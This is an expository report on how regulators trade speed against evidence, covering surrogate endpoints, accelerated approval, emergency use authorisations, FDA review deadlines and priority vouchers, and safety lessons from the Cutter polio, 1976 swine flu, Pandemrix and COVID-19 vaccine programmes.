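People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, reasoning that this would save lives. CAST tested that reasoning in people who had survived a heart attack and had few or no symptoms from the extra beats. The researchers first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats, which was the surrogate measure. They then randomly assigned only the patients who passed this test to continue the drug or receive a placebo.

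After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The death rates were 8.3% and 3.5%, a difference of about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The drugs multiplied the death rate by about 2.4, an increase of about 140%, not the 250% that Kessler stated.

The extra beats were a warning sign, but suppressing them did not remove the danger. A drug can affect survival through the marker and in other ways. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, but they could also cause fatal rhythms in damaged hearts, and this harm outweighed any benefit from the suppression. Data on untreated patients could not have revealed the harm, so finding it required a trial that counted deaths, and fewer than 1,500 participants were enough.

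The FDA had approved both drugs for more serious rhythm disorders, before accelerated approval existed. Doctors had then extended their use because of the drugs' effect on the surrogate.

A surrogate can also make an effective drug look ineffective. Kessler's example was gamma interferon, a treatment for a rare immune disorder in children, which helped patients without producing the expected change in a marker. A regulator who relied on the marker alone might have abandoned it. HIV researchers eventually found a better surrogate, the amount of virus in the blood, but they needed trials in which they tracked illness and death to establish that it was reliable.

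### The record of accelerated approval

In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department examined the first three decades of accelerated approval. The FDA had granted it 278 times by the end of 2021. In 104 of those cases the confirmatory trials were incomplete, and in 35 of the 104 at least one trial had passed its original completion date. Many of the others were not due yet, so 35 is the better measure of delay.

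Even a completed trial may not show whether a drug helps patients live longer or better. In a 2024 paper in *JAMA*, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved by this route between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 20 had been shown to lengthen life or improve its quality. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, in many cases because the drug delayed tumour growth, itself a surrogate for longer life. Manufacturers had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved.

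Makena shows how long an ineffective drug can stay in use. It is a synthetic hormone that doctors injected weekly to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. In the trial behind its approval, a little over a third of the women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. The FDA accepted fewer early births as a surrogate for healthier babies and granted accelerated approval in February 2011.

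The confirmatory trial took until 2018 and involved 1,708 women. Makena failed on both the surrogate, early birth, and the outcome that mattered, the newborns' health. Among women on Makena, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, and serious complications or death were about as common among newborns in both groups.

The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer contested it, and the agency did not revoke the approval until April 2023, four years after the first news of the result. The company argued that the second trial had tested the wrong women. Because American doctors could already prescribe Makena, about three quarters of the participants came from other countries, and only 22% of the placebo group gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% in the first trial. The drug may have helped women at higher risk, but the 55% was well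 above what the first trial's planners had expected, which may have made the drug look better than it was. Early approval made the dispute harder to settle because it discouraged the women doctors most wanted to study from joining the second trial.

The problem was already known in 1994, when Kessler said the FDA should do better at making sure confirmatory trials were on their way when it granted approval. In *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for INVIRASE Brand Saquinavir*, Harrington (1995) recorded that TAG had made its support for any protease inhibitor conditional on such trials being "well underway". In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to require that confirmatory trials be under way before approval. The same law made companies report on the trials' progress every six months and created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. A trial that is already recruiting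 when the drug goes on sale can still lose participants, but the company can no longer put off starting it.

### Emergency use authorisation

US law also lets the FDA permit the use of an unapproved product in an emergency. The health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify it. The FDA must then find that the disease is serious or life-threatening, that it is "reasonable to believe" the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. Officials must consider any available trial data, but the law does not require a trial.

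Kessler described the same "may be effective" threshold for an earlier scheme, from 1987, that gave seriously ill patients drugs still awaiting approval.

| Route | What the evidence must show | Status of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel track | The drug is promising | Unapproved |
| Treatment use before approval (1987) | The drug may be effective | Unapproved |
| Emergency use authorisation | It is reasonable to believe the product may be effective, and its benefits outweigh its risks | Unapproved, and permitted only while the authorisation lasts |
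| Accelerated approval | A change in a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit | Approved, on condition of later trials |
| Traditional approval | Substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled trials | Approved |

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two old malaria drugs, for patients in hospital with COVID-19. Laboratory experiments had suggested they could stop the virus, and a small, non-randomised French study had reported encouraging results. The authorisation covered only patients who could not take part in a trial, so in principle it would not draw patients away from trials.

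Less than a month later the FDA warned of dangerous heart rhythms in patients taking the drugs. On 15 June it revoked the authorisation, having concluded that it was no longer reasonable to believe the drugs might be effective. By then the British RECOVERY trial had found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths in hospital. That trial began in the same month as the authorisation, so the claim that there was no time for a test was wrong.

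Publicity for the drugs also drew researchers away from other treatments. In July 2020, the news outlet STAT found that roughly one in six of about 1,200 COVID-19 trials tested hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, and that many trials of all kinds were too small to be useful. Despite the publicity, one National Institutes of Health trial among outpatients had enrolled only about 20 of a planned 2,000 people when the agency closed it. It is hard to say how much of this the authorisation caused, because politicians and the press had already promoted the drugs and the authorisation did not apply to outpatients.

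Convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of the blood of people who have recovered, did more to displace trials. In April 2020 the US government backed an access programme run by the Mayo Clinic, and by late August more than 70,000 patients had received plasma through it. The programme had no untreated control group, so researchers could only compare patients whose plasma happened to contain many antibodies with those whose plasma contained few. The first group died somewhat less often. The FDA authorised plasma on 23 August. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said that it would save 35 of every 100 patients, but admitted the next day that he had presented a relative reduction as an absolute one.

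American trials of plasma struggled to recruit because patients could get it without the chance of receiving a placebo. If 25% of hospital patients die without treatment, a trial needs about 6,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 22%. More than ten times that many had received plasma through the programme by August. The RECOVERY trial later found no benefit for hospital patients in general, and the FDA narrowed its authorisation in 2021.

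Plasma could help when given early. In a later American trial of 1,181 outpatients treated soon after their symptoms began, 2.9% of those who received it went into hospital, compared with 6.3% of the control group. The access programme had treated people in hospital, often too late. An early randomised trial that also enrolled outpatients might have shown doctors which patients plasma helped while they still had few other treatments. Harrington had similarly complained that thousands of people took ddI, but most did so in a way that could not show whether it worked.

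### Deadlines for reading the evidence

A regulator can also save time by reviewing the same amount of evidence faster. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency has promised to finish nine in ten reviews by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs. For other drugs, it was originally twelve months and became ten in 1997. If the agency misses too many deadlines, it can lose some of the fees that pay its staff.

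The deadlines changed the timing of decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Approvals did not cluster this way before 1992.

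Whether the rush made drugs less safe is disputed. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of others. The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five of the agency's severe "black box" warnings on drug labels, but said that the FDA's records were missing many more. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved just before a deadline and 5% of the 226 others.

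These percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. With so few drugs, four or five errors can change the comparison a lot.

The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and used more measures of safety. The odds of a later black box warning were about 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were about 6.9 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that officials under pressure cut short the final discussions of labels and risk management plans. But difficult applications may take longer and so reach the deadline more often. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing the drugs with others that took about as long to approve before deadlines existed, and they say that the result held.

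An FDA economist and two colleagues (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) disagreed in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported that the 2012 data still contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. The FDA had an interest in that result, as Carpenter did in defending a published finding, and there were too few unsafe drugs to rule out either analysis. It is well established that deadlines bunch approvals together, but much less certain that they increase the number of dangerous drugs approved. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that even if they do, patients who got useful drugs sooner may have gained more than others lost.

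### The priority vouchers of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA, under its then commissioner, Marty Makary, announced "national priority vouchers" that would cut a drug's review from 10–12 months to one or two. A company had to show that its product served at least one of five priorities, including public health crises, unmet medical needs and affordable prices. The drug still had to meet the usual legal standards, so the scheme did not officially shorten any trial. Companies could submit parts of an application as they finished them and had more contact with FDA staff. A panel of senior officials discussed the reviewers' recommendations, and the relevant FDA centre made the final decision.

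Former officials doubted that reviewers could do the work properly in that time. Peter Stein, who had headed the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's conference report *DIA*. Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* (2026) reports that Richard Pazdur, who briefly ran the agency's drug centre in 2025, called the agency's emphasis on speed "sophomoric" and wanted efficiency instead. It adds that Janet Woodcock, once the agency's second-ranking official, told the same meeting that the burden would fall on review staff and probably on every other application. FDA officials had complained about an earlier voucher scheme in a 2016 government report, cited by the consumer group CSPI (2026), saying that it interfered with their ability to set priorities by public health need.

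According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026), the FDA's selection of drugs was also opaque and its five priorities were poorly defined, even though Makary had put the value of a voucher at more than $100 million. Some vouchers went to weight-loss drugs whose makers had agreed with the Trump administration to lower certain prices. An urgent need justifies a quick review, but a price agreement does not make a disease more urgent to treat.

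Vouchers sometimes saved less time than the headline figure. Many went to new uses of existing drugs, and Ryan Conrad, a former FDA official, told Axios that some of those reviews would probably have taken less than ten months anyway (*FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence*, 2026). But the scheme brought approval forward by eight months or more for several drugs, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). By November 2026, the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers.

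It is too early to tell from those 12 drugs whether the fast reviews were safe. If hurried approvals led to severe safety problems 15% of the time, as in Carpenter's corrected 2008 figures, there would still be about a 14% chance of seeing none among 12 drugs, even after years of use. Most of these drugs have been on sale for only a few months.

On 12 November 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the scheme. Makary had left in May, and the agency had awarded no vouchers since. One source told Reuters that applications stayed open but did not advance. The health department disputes this and says the pilot continues while officials study comments from a public hearing in June. According to McGovern's account of the Reuters report, career scientists have regained control of the timetable for the nine drugs still under review.

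## Which hurried vaccine programmes caused harm?

A drug approved too early mostly endangers people who are already ill, but vaccines go to healthy people, sometimes to millions within weeks, so even a rare fault can injure many who would never have caught the disease. This happened with polio vaccine in the United States in 1955, swine flu vaccine there in 1976, and the pandemic flu vaccine Pandemrix in Europe in 2009. The polio case is the only one of the three in which officials had dropped a test that would probably have prevented the injuries.

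### The Cutter polio vaccine, 1955

In 1954 about 50 in every 100,000 children aged 5 to 9 developed paralytic polio in the parts of the United States where researchers were testing a new vaccine. Jonas Salk of the University of Pittsburgh had made it by treating poliovirus with formaldehyde until it could no longer infect anyone but could still provoke immunity. A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, organised the trial, which involved more than 1.8 million children and was the largest clinical test in history, as Brandt recounts in *Polio, Politics, Publicity, and Duplicity* (1978). On 12 April 1955 the trial's evaluator, Thomas Francis, announced that the vaccine was 80 to 90% effective in the areas that had used a placebo. The government licensed six manufacturers the same day and had cleared 13 lots of vaccine by the next day.

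The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) says that the service's laboratory began reviewing manufacturers' records in January so that vaccine could be ready by the summer polio season. One official had predicted that the public would "want action in hours".

The government relaxed the checks on manufacturing, though nobody shortened the trial. During the trial, three laboratories had tested every lot: the manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's. Companies were also supposed to make eleven safe lots in a row before anyone could use any of them. Neither condition applied to the licensed vaccine. Manufacturers sent in a written record of each lot they wanted to sell, and the government laboratory released most lots based on those records. It completed its own cell-culture tests on about half of the lots and monkey tests on six.

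The records did not cover lots that a manufacturer had thrown away. Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company, had found live virus in 9 of its 27 lots and discarded them. It did not tell the government, and the rules did not require it to. The trial could not have exposed Cutter's problem either, because it used vaccine from only two other companies, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly.

Warnings had come as early as March 1954, when the government laboratory found live virus in two of the first six lots it tested, and two more failed the manufacturers' own tests. William Workman, who ran the laboratory, wrote that an unsafe lot might still pass the test. He recommended postponing the trial, and the organisers delayed it by four weeks. Bernice Eddy, who tested vaccines under Workman, reportedly found that three of six batches paralysed monkeys, but the committee that advised on licensing never learned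 of it. According to the official calendar, the laboratory had fully tested six production lots by 12 April 1955 and found no live virus, though these may have been different lots from Eddy's.

#### Why the virus survived

Salk relied mainly on the formaldehyde treatment for safety, and less on tests of the finished vaccine. Samples from the first two or three days of treatment showed the amount of live virus falling by a constant factor each day. Cornfield, Halperin and Moore give an example in *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine* in which it falls about 250-fold a day. After two and a half days, 0.5 cubic centimetres (cc) holds about one infectious dose, and tests of ordinary size can no longer track the decline. If the decline continued at the same rate until the sixth day, there would be one infectious dose in 125 million cc, enough for 125 million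 children's injections of 1 cc each.

But suppose that clumps of tissue shield a tiny fraction of the virus from the formaldehyde. The measurements for the first two and a half days would look the same, and then the decline would stop. In the statisticians' example, it stops at one infectious dose in every 50 cc, however long the treatment lasts. The statisticians also compared 29 real curves from one manufacturer, of which 12 came from vaccine components that had failed the test for live virus and 17 from components that had passed. The early part of the curve, which was a surrogate endpoint, did not distinguish the two groups.

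*The Cutter Incident*, Treanor's (2006) review of Paul Offit's book on the affair, lists several other things that went wrong at Cutter: a highly virulent strain of virus, insensitive tests and a switch to glass filters that had seemed trivial.

The size of the test mattered too. If a vaccine contains m virus particles per cc, scattered at random, and testers examine v cc, the chance that they find none is e^(−mv). With 5 particles per litre, a 500 cc test misses the contamination 8% of the time. The rules adopted after the incident called for testing a total of 2,500 cc for each strain of virus, which would miss the same contamination less than once in 100,000 times. Both figures assume that the test detects every particle, which Cornfield and colleagues doubted.

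#### The harm, and whether better testing would have prevented it

By the evening of 26 April, two weeks after licensing, officials knew of six children with suspected polio who had received Cutter's vaccine. The company recalled it the next day, after about 400,000 people had received it. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted 204 cases, of which 158 were paralytic and 11 fatal. Seventy-nine of the cases were in vaccinated people. Vaccinated children had also passed the virus on, leading to 105 cases in their families and 20 in the wider community. Later accounts differ slightly. DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation* gives about 164 people paralysed, 10 dead and an estimated 200,000 infected, most of whom would have had mild symptoms or none.

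The injuries were concentrated in particular lots. Two lots used in Idaho accounted for 67 of the 204 cases, at a rate of about 152 per 100,000 injections. Other affected lots used in school clinics had rates of 12 to 15 per 100,000. Batch testing is meant to find faults that affect some lots more than others.

Victor Haas, a senior official at the National Institutes of Health, argued that more testing and inspection would not have prevented the incident. Brandt calls this dubious, and later tests support that doubt. After the recall, laboratories examined 16 of the 17 lots Cutter had distributed. They tested less than 6 litres of vaccine in cell culture and also used several hundred monkeys. They found live virus in all six lots associated with an excess of polio, and in two others. Researchers had given some of the monkeys cortisone to make them more sensitive to the virus, so the usual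 tests might have missed some of these lots.

The rule of eleven good lots would probably have stopped Cutter before anyone retested those lots. If a third of lots fail at random, the chance of eleven passes in a row is (2/3)¹¹, or about 1%. But failures may not be random, since two manufacturers reported trouble in May 1955 after long runs of good lots. Organisers had not followed the rule strictly in 1954 either. Cornfield and colleagues found that two lots in the field trial came from a run with apparent failures before and after them. Scientists later re-examined the slides and decided that all four lots had contained no live virus.

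Proper batch testing would therefore very probably have caught most of the contamination, and it need not have delayed vaccination until after the summer. The government recommended suspending vaccination on 7 May, began clearing vaccine again on 13 May and agreed stricter requirements with the manufacturers by 27 May. Officials expected the new tests to slow production at first, but not to lengthen it substantially once they were in place. Manufacturers released 37.5 million cc under those requirements by the end of the year, with no known further cases.

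Skipping the testing lost more time than it saved. Time (1955) reported that only 6.5 million children, instead of a planned 20 million, had received the polio vaccine when officials published their findings on Cutter.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January and February 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with flu. One left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Harvey Fineberg, a physician, told WNYC Studios that the virus was of the same type as the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic. He and the political scientist Richard Neustadt later wrote the government's study of what followed, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which examined how so few cases led to a plan to vaccinate almost the whole country.

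In March, David Sencer, head of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), sent the health department a memo that gave his superiors two weeks to decide. It combined proposals to make the vaccine and to inject everyone with it. President Gerald Ford accepted both.

Only manufacturing had to start that soon, because companies needed to prepare the virus and buy the eggs in which to grow it. In the book's chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that leaders should have separated the decision to manufacture the vaccine from the decision to inject it from the start. Sencer could have made the injections depend on a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. The country could then have had vaccine ready while waiting to see whether people needed it.

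Waiting would have been risky, because a pandemic could have spread while health workers were still giving injections, making some people ill before their turn. State officials who had doubted the programme told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of the virus reappearing. Nobody tested that claim, and Neustadt and Fineberg admit that they write with hindsight. But the states that doubted the danger were still unprepared six months after Ford's announcement, so immediate approval had done less to prepare the country than it seemed to.

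The officials' reasoning also left out the possibility that the vaccine would injure people. Reuel Stallones, a member of the committee that advised Sencer, summarised the reasoning as a table of four outcomes, based on whether there was a pandemic and whether there was a vaccination programme. Only a pandemic without a programme counted as avoidable harm to public health, so vaccinating the country against a disease that never arrived appeared harmless.

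Almost every expert Sencer consulted thought a pandemic less likely than not, but he and his superior, Theodore Cooper, refused to give a probability. Ford heard that a pandemic was possible and that its probability was unknown. Nobody had specified what evidence would lower that probability, so when no new cases appeared through the spring and summer, Ford had no agreed reason to change the plan. Russell Alexander, a committee member, had asked what evidence would change it, but the committee never answered. In 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended fixed points for formally re-evaluating any programme that starts from very limited data.

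#### Trials and liability

Researchers ran the usual field trials of the vaccine that spring, and officials reviewed the first results in June. They still had to work out the right doses for children, a step the original plan had not allowed for.

Liability delayed the programme more than testing did. After the Cutter incident, a jury had found Cutter liable, though not negligent, because its vaccine had caused the disease it was meant to prevent. Offit argues that the verdict set a precedent that almost destroyed the American vaccine industry, and Treanor finds the argument convincing. In 1976 insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who then delayed. Congress responded by passing a law, in about a week, that made the federal government liable for claims. Neustadt and Fineberg think the bill would have stalled without an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease that summer, which was unrelated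 to flu but made an epidemic seem real.

#### A harm that no practical trial would have found

Vaccination against swine flu began in the autumn of 1976. By December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and doctors were reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome among them. Epidemiologists debated whether there were more cases than would have occurred naturally or whether doctors were simply looking harder. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* recounts that they concluded the excess was real, and the government suspended the programme. The usual estimate is about 1 excess case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases among the 45 million or so who received the vaccine in all.

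A trial that vaccinated 10,000 people would have had about a 10% chance of including even one of these extra cases. One case would have proved nothing, because the syndrome also occurs naturally. It affects about 2 people per 100,000 a year, according to *Is an Increased Risk of Developing Guillain–Barré Syndrome Associated with Seasonal Influenza*. That rate gives about 0.2 cases per 100,000 in any six weeks, the period in which researchers usually look for a link to a vaccine. For an 80% chance of detecting the excess, a trial would have needed more than a million vaccinated people and as many unvaccinated ones, which is the scale of a national campaign.

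Testing could not have prevented these injuries, but delaying the decision to vaccinate could have. The swine flu virus never spread, so the vaccine would have stayed in storage under the trigger for vaccination that Neustadt and Fineberg proposed. If the virus had spread, the vaccine's protection would have far outweighed a 1 in 100,000 risk of injury.

### Pandemrix, 2009

In the spring of 2009 a new H1N1 flu virus appeared in Mexico and spread quickly. Early reports suggested that it killed 0.4% of those who fell ill, many of them young adults, according to *History of narcolepsy at Stanford University*. The World Health Organization urged manufacturers to mass-produce vaccine before winter. The danger was much better established than in 1976, since the virus was already spreading around the world, but the virus proved far less deadly than the early reports implied.

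European regulators had a "mock-up" procedure that let a company submit a file on a pandemic vaccine before any pandemic began, with trial results for a version made from a different virus. When a pandemic came, the company would replace the virus, keep the rest of the formula and submit limited new data. GSK obtained approval for a bird flu version of Pandemrix in 2008, and regulators cleared the H1N1 version in September 2009. Much of the testing had therefore taken place in advance, but regulators relied on results from a related vaccine instead of a full trial of the one people would receive.

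Pandemrix also contained AS03, an adjuvant (an ingredient that strengthens the immune response). Trials had found acceptable short-term reactions to AS03, but *AS03- and MF59-Adjuvanted Influenza Vaccines in Children* describes the safety data available before distribution as limited. Later trials in children found more pain and swelling than with vaccines that lacked it. Finland had no other pandemic vaccine and began vaccinating on 12 October 2009. More than 30 million people in Europe eventually received Pandemrix.

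#### How doctors found the link

Narcolepsy is a lifelong disorder that causes overwhelming sleepiness and, in many patients, sudden loss of muscle control. The Finnish neurologist Markku Partinen suspected a link with the Pandemrix vaccine in one child in December 2009, and colleagues discussed it in February 2010. The public learned of the concern only in August, after reports from Finland and Sweden and long after the vaccination campaigns had ended, according to *Narcolepsy and H1N1 influenza immunology a decade later*. British doctors nevertheless used Pandemrix again in the winter of 2010–11 because ordinary flu vaccine was in short supply.

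A Finnish study found that narcolepsy was about 13 times as common in vaccinated people aged 4 to 19 as in unvaccinated ones. *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England* reports a 14-fold increase in people under 19. The absolute risk was small and varied between countries. England had about 1.9 extra cases per 100,000 doses among under-19s. *Safety of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Vaccines* gives a risk across the European studies of about 1 extra case per 18,400 doses in children and adolescents, and about 1 per 181,000 in adults.

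Publicity may have exaggerated the increase, because parents and doctors who had heard of the link may have recognised narcolepsy sooner in vaccinated children. But publicity could not explain Partinen's suspicion, which came eight months earlier, and a 13-fold increase is hard to attribute to faster diagnosis alone.

A full-sized trial would probably have missed it. By the rule of three, researchers would have had to vaccinate about 55,000 children for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case caused by the vaccine. To show an excess over the natural rate, they would have needed roughly 170,000 children in each of two groups, assuming a 13-fold increase. Most of the Finnish cases began within half a year of vaccination, so researchers would also have had to follow the children for months, and winter would have passed before they had a result.

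Given the early figures, officials might reasonably have gone ahead even if they had known the risk. If a third of children had caught the virus and 0.4% of those had died, about 130 in every 100,000 children would have died, compared with about 5 cases of narcolepsy. The decision looks much worse at the real death rate. As in 1976, it depended on a forecast of how bad the disease would be, but in 2009 the virus had already appeared, so officials did not have the option of waiting to see whether it would.

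#### What may have caused the narcolepsy

In the form of narcolepsy that followed Pandemrix, patients lose the brain cells that make hypocretin, a chemical that keeps people awake. The leading explanation is that the immune system destroys these cells. Nearly all patients carry a particular variant of an immune gene. Part of the flu virus may also resemble something in these cells closely enough for an immune response against the virus to spread to them. Direct evidence for this resemblance has been hard to establish. In 2014, researchers retracted a prominent paper that reported such evidence, because they could not reproduce a key result.

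The adjuvant cannot be the whole explanation. Arepanrix, a similar GSK vaccine used mainly in Canada and Latin America, also contained AS03, but *Safety of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Vaccines* found no increased risk after it. Possible reasons include differences in how the two factories prepared the viral proteins, who received the vaccines, and how closely doctors monitored recipients.

The virus itself may also have played a part. Researchers in China found three times as much narcolepsy after the pandemic, apparently unrelated to vaccination. Finnish researchers therefore looked for signs of past H1N1 infection in the blood of children with narcolepsy. Their paper, *No Serological Evidence of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Virus Infection*, suggests that infection does not explain the rise in Finland. *From discovery to licensure, the Adjuvant System story*, an account of GSK's adjuvants, stated in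 2016 that there was still no clear evidence that the vaccine had caused the disease. The European studies make a causal link much more likely than not, though nobody has established the mechanism.

### Harms that tests could find, and harms that needed surveillance

| Programme | Harm among those vaccinated | Test that could have found it before use | Time from first use to public alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
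| Cutter polio vaccine | About 20 polio cases per 100,000 people, plus more cases among their contacts | Checks of each lot for live virus | Two weeks |
| Swine flu vaccine | About 1 case of Guillain-Barré syndrome per 100,000 people | None of practical size | Under three months |
| Pandemrix | About 5 cases of narcolepsy per 100,000 doses in children | None of practical size | Ten months |

The Cutter injuries were easy to recognise. Most vaccinated patients fell ill between 4 and 14 days after the injection, and 43 of 55 paralysed patients with complete records first lost movement in the injected limb. Idaho usually had very little polio in spring, so its sudden outbreak stood out. Narcolepsy, by contrast, develops gradually and may take a long time to diagnose. A regulator who defers testing until after release therefore cannot count on a quick warning.

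Surveillance also works better when people know what to look for. Because the 1976 swine flu vaccine had been linked to Guillain-Barré syndrome, European researchers watched for the syndrome during the 2009 campaign. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines* estimates that the rate roughly doubled after vaccination, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 3.2 times the usual rate. Alert neurologists noticed the rise in narcolepsy. *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence* points out that narcolepsy was not among the conditions that the European Medicines Agency had encouraged countries to follow.

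### The effect on trust

*Vaccine Hesitancy* traces some later distrust of drug companies to the Cutter incident, but also says the decline of polio made vaccines in general more acceptable. Parents could see within months that the polio vaccine worked. In upstate New York in 1955, paralytic polio struck 4.0 per 100,000 vaccinated children aged 6 to 10 and 20.9 per 100,000 unvaccinated ones, according to preliminary figures from Langmuir and colleagues. The government could also point to a specific fault that it had corrected.

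The swine flu programme had no such success to offset the injuries it caused. *Reflections* faults Sencer for paying too little attention to how the most likely outcome, no pandemic, would affect the CDC's credibility. The programme also disrupted other flu vaccination. When Joseph Califano became health secretary in early 1977, he had to decide whether to release stocks of flu vaccine that the government was still withholding because of the link with Guillain-Barré syndrome. Pandemrix's effect on trust is harder to isolate, because many Europeans also doubted that a mild pandemic had justified mass vaccination.

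## How were COVID-19 vaccines tested in under a year?

European regulators cleared Pandemrix quickly in 2009 because GSK had already tested a version made from another flu virus. When COVID-19 appeared, there was no licensed vaccine against any human coronavirus, and new vaccines often took ten years or more to develop. But the FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence. Developers saved most of the time by removing the waits between tests. They also postponed or replaced a few tests, and the FDA accepted a shorter follow-up than it requires for a full licence.

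### Where the time went

Researchers had done part of the usual ten years' work before the pandemic. They had studied two related coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, and knew that a vaccine should train the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. Others had worked for decades on messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells the instructions for the spike, so developers can work from the virus's genetic sequence without growing the virus. BioNTech, a German company, began work on 10 January 2020, the day the sequence came out.

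Companies normally spend much of the remaining time waiting. Each phase of testing costs more than the one before, so they usually study the results of one phase before paying for the next. In May 2020 the US government set up Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments, to take on much of that financial risk. By the end of the year it had committed about $13 billion. It backed six vaccines based on three technologies, in case one technology failed. Pfizer paid for its own trials, but a government order for 100 million doses guaranteed it a buyer if the vaccine worked.

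According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit for Congress, the six vaccine developers generally followed the traditional steps. One company took three weeks to review its data and prepare for phase 3, although the review alone might normally have taken six months. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before finishing phase 1, but only after collecting early safety and antibody results from a small group.

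Companies did postpone or skip some tests. At least half of the companies began human trials before completing certain animal studies. They ran those studies alongside the trials or relied on results from other vaccines of the same type. One company told GAO that it had no time to find the lowest effective dose, so it chose a dose that people tolerated and that seemed most likely to work, accepting that it might be higher than necessary.

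| What people did | Way of shortening | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Drew on earlier research into coronaviruses and mRNA | None | Nothing |
| Ran animal studies alongside the first human trials | Overlapping | Some warning before volunteers received the vaccine |
| Used animal results from similar vaccines | Substituting | Direct evidence about the new vaccine |
| Began phase 3 before earlier phases ended | Overlapping | Time to learn from the smaller trials |
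| Left the search for the lowest effective dose until later | Deferring | Assurance that the dose was no higher than necessary |
| Made vaccine before the trial results | Overlapping | Money, if the vaccine failed |
| Reviewed data as they arrived ("rolling review") | Overlapping | Little except staff time |
| Ran large trials where infection was common | None | No evidence of short-term benefit |
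| Accepted two months' follow-up instead of six | Shrinking, with the rest deferred | Evidence about later harms and lasting protection |

Early manufacturing put money at risk, but expanding production could also change the vaccine. Pfizer moved to larger batches during development. The FDA's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine Emergency Use Authorization Review Memorandum* accepts the change based on a comparison between six batches from the old process and one from the new, with more to follow. Pfizer also had to send the agency test certificates for every lot at least 48 hours before distributing it.

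In early 2021, workers at a Baltimore factory contaminated about 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with ingredients from AstraZeneca's. Unlike in the Cutter incident, quality checks found the contamination before anyone received those doses.

### The Pfizer-BioNTech trial

From 27 July 2020, researchers at 152 sites in six countries randomly assigned 43,548 people aged 16 or over to receive two doses, three weeks apart, of either the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine or a saltwater placebo. Of these people, 43,448 had at least one injection. Neither the participants nor the staff who assessed their safety knew who had received the vaccine. When a participant developed a symptom such as a fever or a cough, a laboratory tested a swab for the virus. The main analysis counted COVID-19 cases that began at least seven days after the second dose in people with no sign of earlier infection.

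There were 170 such cases, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Researchers had followed the two groups for 2,214 and 2,222 person-years, so the calculation is:

efficacy = 1 − (8 / 2,214) / (162 / 2,222) ≈ 95%

The 95% confidence interval for efficacy ran from 90.3% to 97.6%. *Written Testimony of Philip R. Krause, M.D* (2024), by the former deputy head of the FDA's vaccine office, says the agency had asked for an efficacy of at least 50%, with statistical confidence that the true figure was at least 30%.

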